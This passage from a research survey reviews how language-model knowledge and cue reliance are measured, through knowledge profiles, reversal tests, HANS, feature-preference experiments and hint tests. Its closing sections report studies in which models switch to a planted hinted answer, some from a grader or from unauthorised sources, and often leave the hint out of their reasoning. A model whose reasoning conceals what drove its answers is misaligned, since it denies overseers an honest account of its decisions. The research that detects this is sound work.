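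| Status | Answers that tie for first place | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent correct | one, and it is right | Canberra |
| Conflicting correct | two, and one is right | Canberra and Sydney |
| Absent | all three | no preference |
| Conflicting wrong | two, and neither is right | Sydney and Melbourne |
| Consistent wrong | one, and it is wrong | Sydney |

Common measures of uncertainty miss these differences. Entropy, for example, measures how widely the probability spreads over the answers. It is about 1.37 bits for a model with two equally likely leading answers (45%, 45% and 10%), and also for a model with one clearly leading answer (60%, 20% and 20%).

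Nobody can observe the true probabilities of free-form answers directly, so Xiao and colleagues estimate them. They write 20 paraphrases of each question, collect 100 answers with written reasoning, and apply a sequence of statistical tests at the 5% level:

1. If significantly more than half of the answers are invalid (refusals, or answers outside the options), the status is absent.
2. If the valid answers don't differ significantly from an even three-way split, the status is also absent.
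3. Otherwise, the procedure looks for two answers that tie above the third, and picks the pair that fits the data best. If no pair fits significantly better than an even split, the status is absent.
4. If one answer of that pair is significantly more frequent than the other, the status is consistent. If not, it is conflicting.

Whether the surviving answers include the right one then decides between "correct" and "wrong".

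The last step depends on statistical significance, so the number of samples affects the classification. Suppose a model gives its three answers 50, 35 and 15 times. The lead of 50 over 35 is not significant, so the model counts as conflicting. With 500, 350 and 150 answers, the proportions are the same but the lead is highly significant, so the model counts as consistent. "Conflicting" is therefore best read as meaning that no answer had a significant lead in 100 samples. Xiao and colleagues found that the classifications settled after about 100 samples, which suggests that such borderline cases are not very common, though they checked this with one model on one data set.

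The method was applied to nine open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters and to four sets of questions, two medical and two general. For most models, the most common status was consistent and correct. When two answers tied, the right one was usually among them. Giving the models a passage containing the answer raised the share of consistent and correct statuses for every model and data set, but it also made guessing more common in some models, such as the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on questions about medical research.

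Shorter, more focused versions of the supporting passage helped models in every status except consistent wrong. When models were consistently wrong, it worked better to name the passage's source and tell the model to trust it over its own memory. Using both methods raised the success rate by an average of 4.3 percentage points. This modest gain supports treating a firm error differently from ignorance.

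Two features of the test make a status an imperfect measure of what a model remembers. The models wrote out their reasoning, so they may have worked out some answers that they could not recall. GPT-4o also wrote the incorrect answer options for the general questions, and a model can sometimes pick the right option because the others look implausible.

### From questions to facts

Both methods classify a model's response to one question, although they vary the question's wording or the examples around it. WikiProfile, the test by Calderon and colleagues, instead classifies facts by comparing the model's responses to different tasks about the same fact. One of its facts concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

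In the two encoding tasks, the model reads the Wikipedia passage and either continues it from the word "bassist" or answers a question about the bassist's name. The model also answers four questions without the passage. Two are direct questions about who the bassist is, one worded much like Wikipedia and the other in everyday language. The other two are reversed questions about which band Paterson formed. Multiple-choice versions of these four questions bring the total to ten tasks per fact.

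Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote and filtered the questions, starting from 10,000 Wikipedia pages, and the team removed 43 faulty facts by hand to leave 2,150. They ran 13 models with and without thinking and collected eight answers per task, about 4.5 million in all. Gemini-2.5-Pro also marked each answer as correct, incorrect, partially correct or other. The grade of a question q is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers).

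A question's grade is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect answers. Partial and "other" answers are left out, so three correct answers, one incorrect, two partial and two "other" give a grade of 3/4. A model passes a question if the grade is above 0.5. It counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two questions with the passage, and as knowing the fact if it passes all four questions without the passage. The team always turns thinking off when testing encoding, to make it harder for a model to reason its way to the answer.

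The combinations make up five profiles. The table shows how four models' facts divide among them.

| Profile | Meaning | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | encoded, known without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | encoded, known only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | encoded, not known even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
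| Encoding failure | neither encoded nor known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Inference without encoding | not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Encoding failures fall from 85% of facts in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter one, while recall failures rise from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models store more facts, though they can't necessarily recall them. But direct recall also rises, from 1% to 36%, so recall failures increase partly because the larger model has encoded more facts that it could fail to recall.

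### How much of the gap comes from the rule

The model in the earlier illustration passed each item independently with a probability of 0.9. It encoded 99% of facts but knew only 66%, and this gap came entirely from the scoring rule. The same model would pass both direct questions for 0.9² = 81% of facts.

GPT-5's actual results are close to these figures. Without thinking, it encoded 95% of the facts. Of those, it passed both direct questions for 83% and all four questions for about 65%. A gap of this size therefore can't by itself establish that recall is the problem. The resemblance also doesn't show that GPT-5 recalls facts as easily as it completes passages, because real items about one fact are not independent.

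The results for rare facts look like stronger evidence, because the same rule applies to rare and popular facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that models store rare facts almost as well as popular ones but have more trouble retrieving them.

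But the rule could produce this pattern too. Suppose a model passes any item about a popular fact with a probability of 0.93 and any item about a rare fact with a probability of 0.77, whether or not it sees the passage. If we again treat the items as independent, the model would encode 99.5% of popular facts and 94.7% of rare ones, but know only 75% and 35%. The gap between popular and rare facts would be about 5 percentage points for encoding and 40 for knowing, even though rare facts are harder by the same amount on every item. It would be fairer to compare results on single items, using the same question with and without the passage.

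The paper's own checks deal with other sources of error:

- **Pass mark.** With a threshold of 0.99 in place of 0.5, the strongest models still encode nearly all the facts, so their encoding scores don't depend on narrow majorities.
- **Number of answers.** With eight answers per question, resampling changes the share of facts that pass a task by no more than about half a percentage point either way.
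- **Grading.** Graders based on Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 answers. Other ways of handling partial answers gave nearly the same profiles.
- **Wording.** In 104 comparisons between formal and everyday phrasings, none showed a significant difference in pass rates.

These checks make it unlikely that noise or poor marking explains the results, but none of them varies the any-of-two and all-of-four rules. The wording check compares overall pass rates, which would still match if a model passed one phrasing for some facts and the other phrasing for an equal number of different facts.

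### Can the passage give the answer away?

A model might also complete a passage correctly by working out the answer from the rest of the passage, which would make the encoding score too high. Switching off thinking prevents long written reasoning, but a model can still make an educated guess in one step.

Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable items. They allowed no passage that contained the answer, and they used a prompted model to reject completions that could be guessed from general knowledge. One example in the model's instructions is a passage that gives the Persian name of the Strait of Hormuz and stops just before "Iran".

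The screen was not very strict, though. One acceptable example in the instructions is a passage about a stadium in Athens that hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of "the first modern Olympics", because a model has to know which Games they were. Another set of instructions uses a passage about the horse-collar tackle in American football. The passage names Roy Williams as the player most associated with the tackle, and the question is what the press calls the rule against it. A reader who had never heard of the rule could guess the answer, "The Roy Williams Rule". The team kept its worked examples out of the final benchmark, but similar items may well have passed the same filters.

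Gemma 3 1B, the weakest model, encoded only 14% of the facts, which suggests that most answers are not obvious from the passages alone. But a stronger model is also better at guessing, so this doesn't show how much of GPT-5's 95% comes from memory. Running the same tasks on events after a model's training cutoff would help, because the model could only get those right by inference.

### Questions in reverse

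The reversed questions in WikiProfile follow up a well-known failure. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, for example that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. Each test fact appeared in only one order, in 30 wordings. The team used GPT-4 to generate the names and descriptions, then paired them at random. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that this kept the facts from conflicting with the model's earlier training.

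| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The failure also showed in the probabilities the model assigned to names. When a question gave the description of someone whose name had come before the description in training, the model gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the same data. Using more data, changing the model size and adding training examples of other facts in both orders didn't help. However, models can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so Berglund and colleagues attribute the failure to what a model generalises from its training text rather than to an inability to handle the logic.

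They looked for the same effect in real facts by asking GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named a parent in 79% of cases, but when given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not her son. This second test is weaker because the researchers didn't know how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data, and because they took the list of pairs from GPT-4's own answers, which guaranteed that it did well in one direction. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 not to discuss private individuals, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Llama-1 models without such training showed the same asymmetry.

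The way a model is trained strongly affects how well it answers reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model that learns partly by filling in blanks, and 0% for Llama, which predicts text from left to right. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. The models did much better on reversed questions.

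The effect is much milder for real facts and recent models. GPT-5 passes both direct questions for 83% of the facts it encodes and both reversed questions for 74%. Many facts probably appear in both orders somewhere in its training data. Calderon and colleagues also found that the disadvantage disappears in multiple choice, where reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. They argue that models store the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

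Multiple choice may not be able to show that a model has the reverse association. If a model is asked which band Bobby Paterson formed, and Love and Money is one of the options, it can start from the band's name and recall its bassist, which is the forward direction. A model with no reverse association could pass this way, so the result is compatible with the original account of the reversal curse. It does show that the model has the fact in some form, which rules out simple ignorance.

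### What thinking recovers

Thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of rare encoded facts by 20 points and of popular ones by 11. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, cutting the gap from nine points to two.

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why thinking helps. Thinking could make answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right. It could also let a model derive the answer from other facts, or help it recall a fact that it has stored. Most of the models whose developers had trained them to think became more consistent, giving the right answer in a larger share of the eight tries, which more variety can't explain. The Gemma 3 models from 4 billion parameters up, which thought only because the prompt told them to, more often gave at least one right answer but became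 less consistent, so variety may be most of the benefit for them.

To separate derivation from retrieval, the team compared facts that the models had encoded with facts that they had not. In the models trained to think, the recovery rate was 40–65% for encoded facts and no more than about 20% for the rest. The team takes this as evidence for retrieval, and adds that the facts need no chain of reasoning. The comparison is suggestive, but facts that a model fails to complete even with a passage are presumably harder in general, so thinking would probably help less with them whether it works by retrieval or derivation.

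On reversed questions, a model could also use thinking to list candidates and check each one in the forward direction. For Paterson, it might try several Scottish bands of the 1980s until one leads it to recall his name. This would combine retrieval with inference, and it would explain why the gap between direct and reversed questions nearly closes.

### From recalling a fact to applying it

A model that can state a fact may still fail at a task that depends on it. Low scores on ordinary tasks don't reveal this, because the model may lack the necessary facts. Kazemnejad, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Knowledge Acquisition-Utilization Gap in Pretrained Language Models*, avoided the problem by building each model's task only from facts that it had already recalled. Their method, XTEVAL, has three steps:

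1. **Extract.** The model completes about 34,000 facts from LAMA, and the researchers keep those it gets right. One might be that Barack Obama graduated from Harvard.
2. **Train.** They turn each of these facts into a search problem. The query asks where Obama graduated, and the model must prefer the statement "Barack Obama graduated from Harvard" to alternatives that change the person, the relation or the university. They fine-tune the model on 60% of the facts.
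3. **Evaluate.** They test it on the remaining 40%. The model has to rank the right statement above several hundred others.

The wrong statements have the same form and use the same stock of names, so matching words between the query and the statement is not enough. The model needs the fact. The researchers then combine the results of the first and last steps:

usable knowledge = share of facts recalled × accuracy on the search task.

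For example, a model that recalls 40% of the facts and solves 75% of the search problems has usable knowledge of 30% of the facts. It recalls another 10% but doesn't apply them.

The main results are for OPT, a family of models that Meta released in 2022. The smallest, with 125 million parameters, recalled 34% of the facts. Only the 13-billion-parameter version, about a hundred times larger, could apply that many. Larger models recalled more, but the gap between the number of facts they recalled and the number they could apply hardly changed. Accuracy also dropped sharply when the test covered different relations from the training, for example when a model trained on universities was tested on birthplaces.

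Kazemnejad and colleagues checked some other explanations. Accuracy stayed about the same when they varied the number of wrong statements in training or built the task from a subset of the recalled facts, as long as the subset included about half or more of them. The standard from the first step is less secure, because some of the facts that OPT "recalled" may have been guesses. The researchers tuned a separate prompt for each relation, and always guessing the most common answer gets 22% of the main LAMA facts right. A model that guessed an answer would have no knowledge to apply.

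The result is now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small and had to learn the search task through a newly added scoring component. A current model would receive the task as an instruction and might fail in quite different ways. "Usable" here also means only that a model succeeds at the task, which doesn't show which internal information caused the success.

### Recognising a change and applying it

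Medical guidelines offer a more current test of application. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes between successive versions of clinical guidelines, such as adding a treatment, restricting who should receive one, or altering a dose. In the main test, a model received the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, and had to write the updated recommendation. It therefore didn't need to remember the change.

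GPT-5 then judged each response on three points: whether it reflected the general direction of the change (recognition), whether it was clinically consistent with the new guideline, and whether it included all the clinically important parts of the change (full incorporation). The table shows six of the 14 models.

| Model | Recognition | Clinically correct | Full incorporation |
|---|---|---|---|
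| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Every model recognised far more changes than it fully incorporated. The gap was 20 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the study, and between 26 and 37 points for the open models. Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones in the same family, but in no comparison was the gap significantly smaller. MedGemma still had a gap despite its medical training.

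Two physicians reviewed 300 of the responses and found a similar pattern, with 92% recognition and 52% full incorporation. This support matters because GPT-5 had also helped to build the benchmark. The sample deliberately oversampled some difficult kinds of cases, so its percentages don't apply to the whole set.

The scoring rule again accounts for part of the gap. A response that gets the direction right passes the first judgement, but the same response fails the second if it omits a single detail. For example, a model that included each important detail with an independent probability of 0.9 would fully incorporate only 59% of changes with five details. Consistent with this, Qwen3 4B was less likely to fully incorporate longer recommendations. The prompt also asked for a concise answer, which may have encouraged models to leave details out.

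Clinical correctness is a better guide to how often a model fails to apply a change in a way that matters. The difference between recognition and clinical correctness is about 6 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 for Qwen3 4B. In the physicians' review, 61 of the 144 incomplete responses were clinically wrong, and the other 83 left something out without contradicting the new guideline.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether models were holding on to the old advice by telling Qwen3 4B to prioritize the new evidence over the old recommendation. The share of responses that kept outdated guidance fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%, but full incorporation rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%. The model seems to have left out new evidence more often than it held on to the old guideline, since before this instruction more than 40% of responses were incomplete and only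 about 6% retained outdated advice.

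## Testing which cues a model relies on

If a model has the right information but doesn't apply it, its answer must depend on something else. A shortcut often gives the same answer as a sound rule. For example, assuming that a country's capital is its largest city gives the right answer for France. Researchers therefore write test items on which the shortcut and the rule give different answers.

### One pair of sentences

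Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Suppose the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". A reader who understands the passive can tell that the hypothesis follows. A model could reach the same answer with a much cruder rule, answering yes whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. If we swap the two nouns in the premise, the hypothesis no longer follows, but the cruder rule still gives the answer yes.

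| Premise | Does "The actor paid the judge" follow? | Answer from word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor | yes | yes |
| The actor was paid by the judge | no | yes |

Both premises contain the same words, so a model that checks only for shared words has to give the same answer twice. One wrong answer in the second row proves little, since the model may have been guessing. A tester needs many items of each kind and a separate score for each kind. A model that always follows the overlap rule gets 100% on the first kind and 0% on the second, while a guesser gets about 50% on both, so the two have about the same average.

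### HANS

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test set of this kind called HANS. The table lists the three shortcuts it covers, each a special case of the one above it. The last two columns give BERT's accuracy after fine-tuning on MNLI, a standard set of 392,702 inference examples.

| Shortcut: the premise implies… | Item on which it fails | BERT where the shortcut is right | BERT where it is wrong |
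|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| any complete clause or phrase inside it (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

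The team wrote ten sentence templates for each shortcut, five where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just because it described something odd. They used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, so unfamiliar verbs are unlikely to explain a model's failures.

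BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set, so its ordinary score didn't reveal a problem. Three models with older designs did even worse than BERT on most of the items that contradict a shortcut. People also found HANS fairly hard, but their errors had a different pattern. Paid online participants averaged 75% when the hypothesis followed and 77% when it didn't. Three linguists averaged 97%.

BERT did sometimes depart from the overlap rule. It got 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, but 39% on some sentences with "and" and about 50% on clauses after words such as "if" and "unless". The 16% in the table is an average over constructions with very different scores. These scores come from small models from 2019 and earlier, but later researchers have kept the test's design.

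### Missing knowledge or an ambiguous task

BERT may have known the difference between paying and being paid but not learned from its training data that the difference mattered. In MNLI, 2,158 examples support the overlap rule and only 261 contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, so a model could get those right by learning a second shortcut about words like "not".

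McCoy and colleagues favour this explanation. The same version of BERT had done well on subject–verb agreement, which requires distinguishing the subject from other nouns, and probes had found grammatical information in its hidden states. Fine-tuning on a comparatively small data set was unlikely to have erased that information.

The team tested the explanation by adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, which made it clear that the shortcuts were wrong. BERT then scored about 100% on all six parts of HANS. But 30,000 examples are enough to teach a model new templates, which weakens this evidence, so the team repeated the training with some constructions left out. BERT still scored 100% on sentences with swapped subjects and objects when it had seen no examples of them, which suggests that it could already tell subjects from objects.

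When the hypothesis followed from the premise in every passive example added to the training data, BERT scored 0% on passive examples where it didn't follow. When the hypothesis never followed in the added examples, BERT scored 0% on those where it did. It had apparently replaced the overlap rule with another shortcut, giving every passive premise the same label. Training data that rule out one shortcut can create another, so a tester has to check for both.

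### Having a feature and preferring it

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) designed the experiments in *Learning Which Features Matter* to separate the two explanations. They trained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a model of the same type as BERT, on 1 million to 1 billion words of text. They compared these with the published version, whose training text they estimate at about 30 billion words.

Their tasks pair one of four linguistic features, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", with one of five surface features, such as whether the sentence contains "the". Here is a simplified version of one of the 20 pairings:

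| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Cats who eat the mice are purring | yes | yes | 1 |
| Training | Cats who are eating mice purr | no | no | 0 |
| Test | Cats who eat mice are purring | yes | no | 1 |
| Test | Cats who are eating the mice purr | no | yes | 0 |

The training sentences fit both rules equally well, so neither rule is a mistake. The test sentences reveal which one the model adopted.

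A model's preference for one feature over the other means little unless the model can detect both. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned each model on control tasks, in which the sentences' labels depended on one feature alone, then tested it on sentences from different templates. They excluded any model that did poorly on the control for either feature.

They measured preference with a linguistic bias score, which is the Matthews correlation between the model's predictions and the linguistic labels on the test sentences:

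score = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and TN are the numbers of correct predictions of label 1 and label 0, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong predictions of each. A score of 1 means the model always followed the linguistic feature, −1 that it always followed the surface feature, and 0 that it favoured neither. If both labels are equally common and the model is equally accurate on each, the score is twice the accuracy minus one, so 90% accuracy gives 0.8.

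Most models passed most of the controls, including many trained on only 1 million words. But models needed about 100 million words to detect two features, the presence of an adjective and the grammatical construction in sentences like "Sue is eager to sleep". When the training data were ambiguous, all the models trained on up to 1 billion words still mostly preferred the surface feature. Only the published model preferred the linguistic feature with any regularity, and even it often chose the surface one. By this measure, RoBERTa needed far more text to prefer linguistic features than to detect them.

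The claim that a model detects a feature depends on the control tasks, because fine-tuning on thousands of clearly labelled sentences could itself teach the model part of that feature. The control for irregular past-tense verbs is the most convincing because its test used verbs that weren't in the fine-tuning data. A model couldn't learn from other verbs that "slept" is irregular, so it must have learned that before fine-tuning.

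The preference also depended on the particular shortcut, so a general claim that a model "uses shortcuts" would hide differences between them. Most models did not rely on sentence length even when it predicted the label perfectly, but showed a strong preference for using whether a sentence was in title case.

### Small doses of clarifying data

Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones on which the two features disagreed, labelled by the linguistic feature. The 1-billion-word models switched to mostly linguistic rules when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the sentences were replaced, and the 10-million- and 100-million-word models when between 0.3% and 1% were. The 1-million-word models never fully switched. In one task, the published model needed only 10 such sentences out of 10,000 to switch.

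This is better evidence about whether the model lacked the knowledge than the 30,000 examples added to HANS. Ten sentences can hardly teach a model the grammar of English verbs, but they can show it that title case is the wrong rule. The other 9,990 sentences also fit the linguistic rule, though, so the model may have learned more about the feature from them. The safest conclusion is that the feature was easily available to the model and the original task gave it no reason to use it. If a model still fails after training on a reasonable amount of clarifying data, it is more likely that it lacks the knowledge.

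### Predicting which feature a model will use

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposes that whether a model relies on a shortcut or the intended feature depends on how easily it can extract each one and on how much of the training data contradicts the shortcut.

They measured ease of extraction by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who already has the sentences. They trained a classifier on a first block of examples, recorded how well it predicted the next block, added that block to the training data, and repeated. Each prediction costs

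−log₂ p(correct label) bits,

so a coin flip costs 1 bit and a correct prediction made with 99% confidence costs about 0.01. If the classifier learns a feature quickly, the total is low. The comparison between the features is then

relative extractability = MDL(shortcut) / MDL(intended feature),

which is above 1 when the intended feature is the easier one.

In an artificial task with sequences of ten numbers, the shortcut was the presence of a 2. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and a small network made no errors once 0.1% of its training examples contradicted the shortcut. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network failed even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut.

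The main experiments used 20 data sets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For example, "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not, although both contain a negative word that could license "ever". A model that relied only on the presence of a negative word would accept both. For each data set, the researchers found the smallest share of contradicting examples at which a model performed almost perfectly. This share tended to be smaller when the intended feature was easier to extract, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was the easier one, models often adopted it without any contradicting examples.

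The result is useful for prediction but is weaker evidence of what a model encodes before fine-tuning. The MDL classifiers could change all of the model's weights, so they measured how quickly the model *learns* a feature. For the grammar data, Lovering and colleagues also measured how easily the intended feature could be extracted by having classifiers separate sentences with both features from sentences with only the shortcut. The fine-tuned model has to solve nearly the same problem, so some correlation is expected. They also say they haven't shown that ease of extraction causes a model to use a feature.

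A feature can also remain easy to extract from a model's hidden states when it is no longer a reliable cue. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) reports this for features that help determine the right answer but aren't enough on their own, such as word overlap in natural language inference. These features stayed extractable even when the training labels no longer depended on them, while an irrelevant cue such as "!!" tended to become harder to extract. Finding a shortcut there is therefore poor evidence that the model relies on it.

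The preference for easy features also appears outside ordinary fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) finds it in models trained by reward. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) puts the ambiguous task in the prompt, where a model has to infer the rule from a few examples. It reports that a simple explanation of each example can steer which feature the model picks, but that there is no obvious way to measure extractability in this setting.

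### Hint tests

Most current models answer questions without fine-tuning for each task, and outsiders can't control what was in their training data. Testers can still put a competing cue in the prompt. In a hint test, the cue is a suggested answer:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question and writes out its reasoning.
2. It answers the same question again, with a hint that points to a different option.
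3. The tester keeps the questions on which it switched to the hinted option.
4. A second model judges whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The switch in the third step is the evidence that the model relies on the hint, since only the hint has changed. The fourth step checks whether a tester could have learned this from the reasoning alone. Turpin and colleagues (2023) had shown that earlier models often switched answers and then justified the new one without mentioning the cue.

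*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) gives an example in which a model was asked which culture was known as the temple-mound builders. The model correctly chose the Mississippian culture, but switched to Hohokam when the prompt added that a Stanford professor favoured that option. In some runs, the model's reasoning explicitly gave the professor's opinion as grounds for the answer. In others, it stated only that the Hohokam built the mounds.

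The researchers also measured how often models changed their answers for no clear reason. This happened in about 1–5% of cases, while the hints typically changed reasoning models' answers in 10–30%. When the professor's opinion changed its answer, DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length, described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model. R1 acknowledged a black square marking the suggested option in only 25% of cases, and all the models almost never acknowledged the effect of a user asking "Are you sure?"

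### How much depends on the judge

The largest of these hint studies is by Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, who tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. He used two rates:

influence rate = switches to the hinted answer / all hinted runs

acknowledgement rate = switches with an acknowledged hint / switches to the hinted answer.

If a model switches its answer on 30 of 100 questions and acknowledges the hint in 20 of those, its influence rate is 30% and its acknowledgement rate is 67%. Someone reading its reasoning would miss the hint's effect on 10 of the 100 questions.

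Average influence rates ranged from 20% to 45%, and acknowledgement rates from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference. Young scored the 10,276 switches caused by written hints in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program first searched for telltale phrases, such as a reference to the professor, and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Three other models then judged the responses that had no match.

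| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by phrases and then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt list this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
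| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor's opinion is the second least acknowledged hint if the model's reasoning has to rely on it, but the most acknowledged if any mention counts. Models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in many of these cases Claude classified the reasoning as not relying on his opinion. Young's conclusion that models acknowledge social pressure least therefore depends on using the stricter count.

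Acknowledgement rates for DeepSeek-R1 vary just as much between studies. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) reported 39% for R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young got 75% for R1 with more explicit hints and, he suggests, a broader definition of acknowledgement. These rates depend on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so comparisons are safest within one study.

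How often a judge finds a mention of the hint also depends on which text the judge reads. In a rougher keyword count, Young found a mention in about 88% of the reasoning traces but only 29% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. This may help explain the low rates in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), which examined the explanations three commercial models gave for their answers to 100 medical questions. When told that a wrong option was correct, ChatGPT-5 chose it 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%, although all three had answered at least 86% of the questions correctly without hints. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, and the other two almost never did.

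### Cues outside the question

A model working as an agent also reads emails, files and search results, any of which may influence it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies…*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with signs of the user's views. These signs were either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output.

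The researchers counted a case as acknowledged only if the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, because reasoning can mention a user's politics without recording any decision to act on them. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the cue came through a tool, and also when they had to infer the user's view from raw material. Misreading doesn't seem to be the main reason, since each of the 11 models that took a separate test identified the user's side from the material more than 80% of the time. Among cues that the models rated as equally clear, the gap in acknowledgment between summaries and raw material was still 13 to 14 percentage points.

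The study provides weaker evidence of reliance than a test with factual questions. Only 43–58% of the counted answers matched the user's side, and each scenario came with users on both sides, so an answer that ignored the cue could match it by chance. The researchers reduced this risk by including only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue. But if tool output influences models less, chance matches would make up more of the total, and the models would seem to hide more than they do.

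### What an unmentioned hint means

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling reasoning unfaithful just because it omits a hint. A short explanation can't include every influence, so it may be incomplete without being false. They drew many samples for each question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance came close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B with 16 samples. It stayed below 50% for two Llama models, and drawing more samples barely raised it when the hint was a black square or a tag.

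The 90% may offer little reassurance to someone who reads only one trace. If samples are independent, a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of them would mention it at least once in 16 tries about 89% of the time, but a single trace would usually not mention it.

Their other, more informative main result is that written reasoning can carry some of a hint's effect without mentioning the hint. They found this by separating the part of the effect that passes through the reasoning from the part that bypasses it. In the temple-mound example, the hint could lead the model to argue for the Hohokam, and that argument could then lead it to the answer. The reasoning would affect the answer without revealing why the model made that argument. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a similar case in which a model used the hinted answer to a trigonometry problem to work backwards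 to an intermediate value. In reply to Zaman and Srivastava, it argues that any notable rate of unfaithful reasoning remains dangerous.

This dispute concerns only the fourth step of a hint test. If a hint reliably changes a model's answers, the model relies on it, whether or not its reasoning mentions the hint. If the hint has no effect, the model may still rely on other cues, because each test covers only the cue that the tester planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points to cases without any planted cue, such as models that answer yes both to "Is X > Y?" and to "Is Y > X?". Something other than the facts must have influenced at least one of those answers, but the contradiction doesn't reveal what it was.

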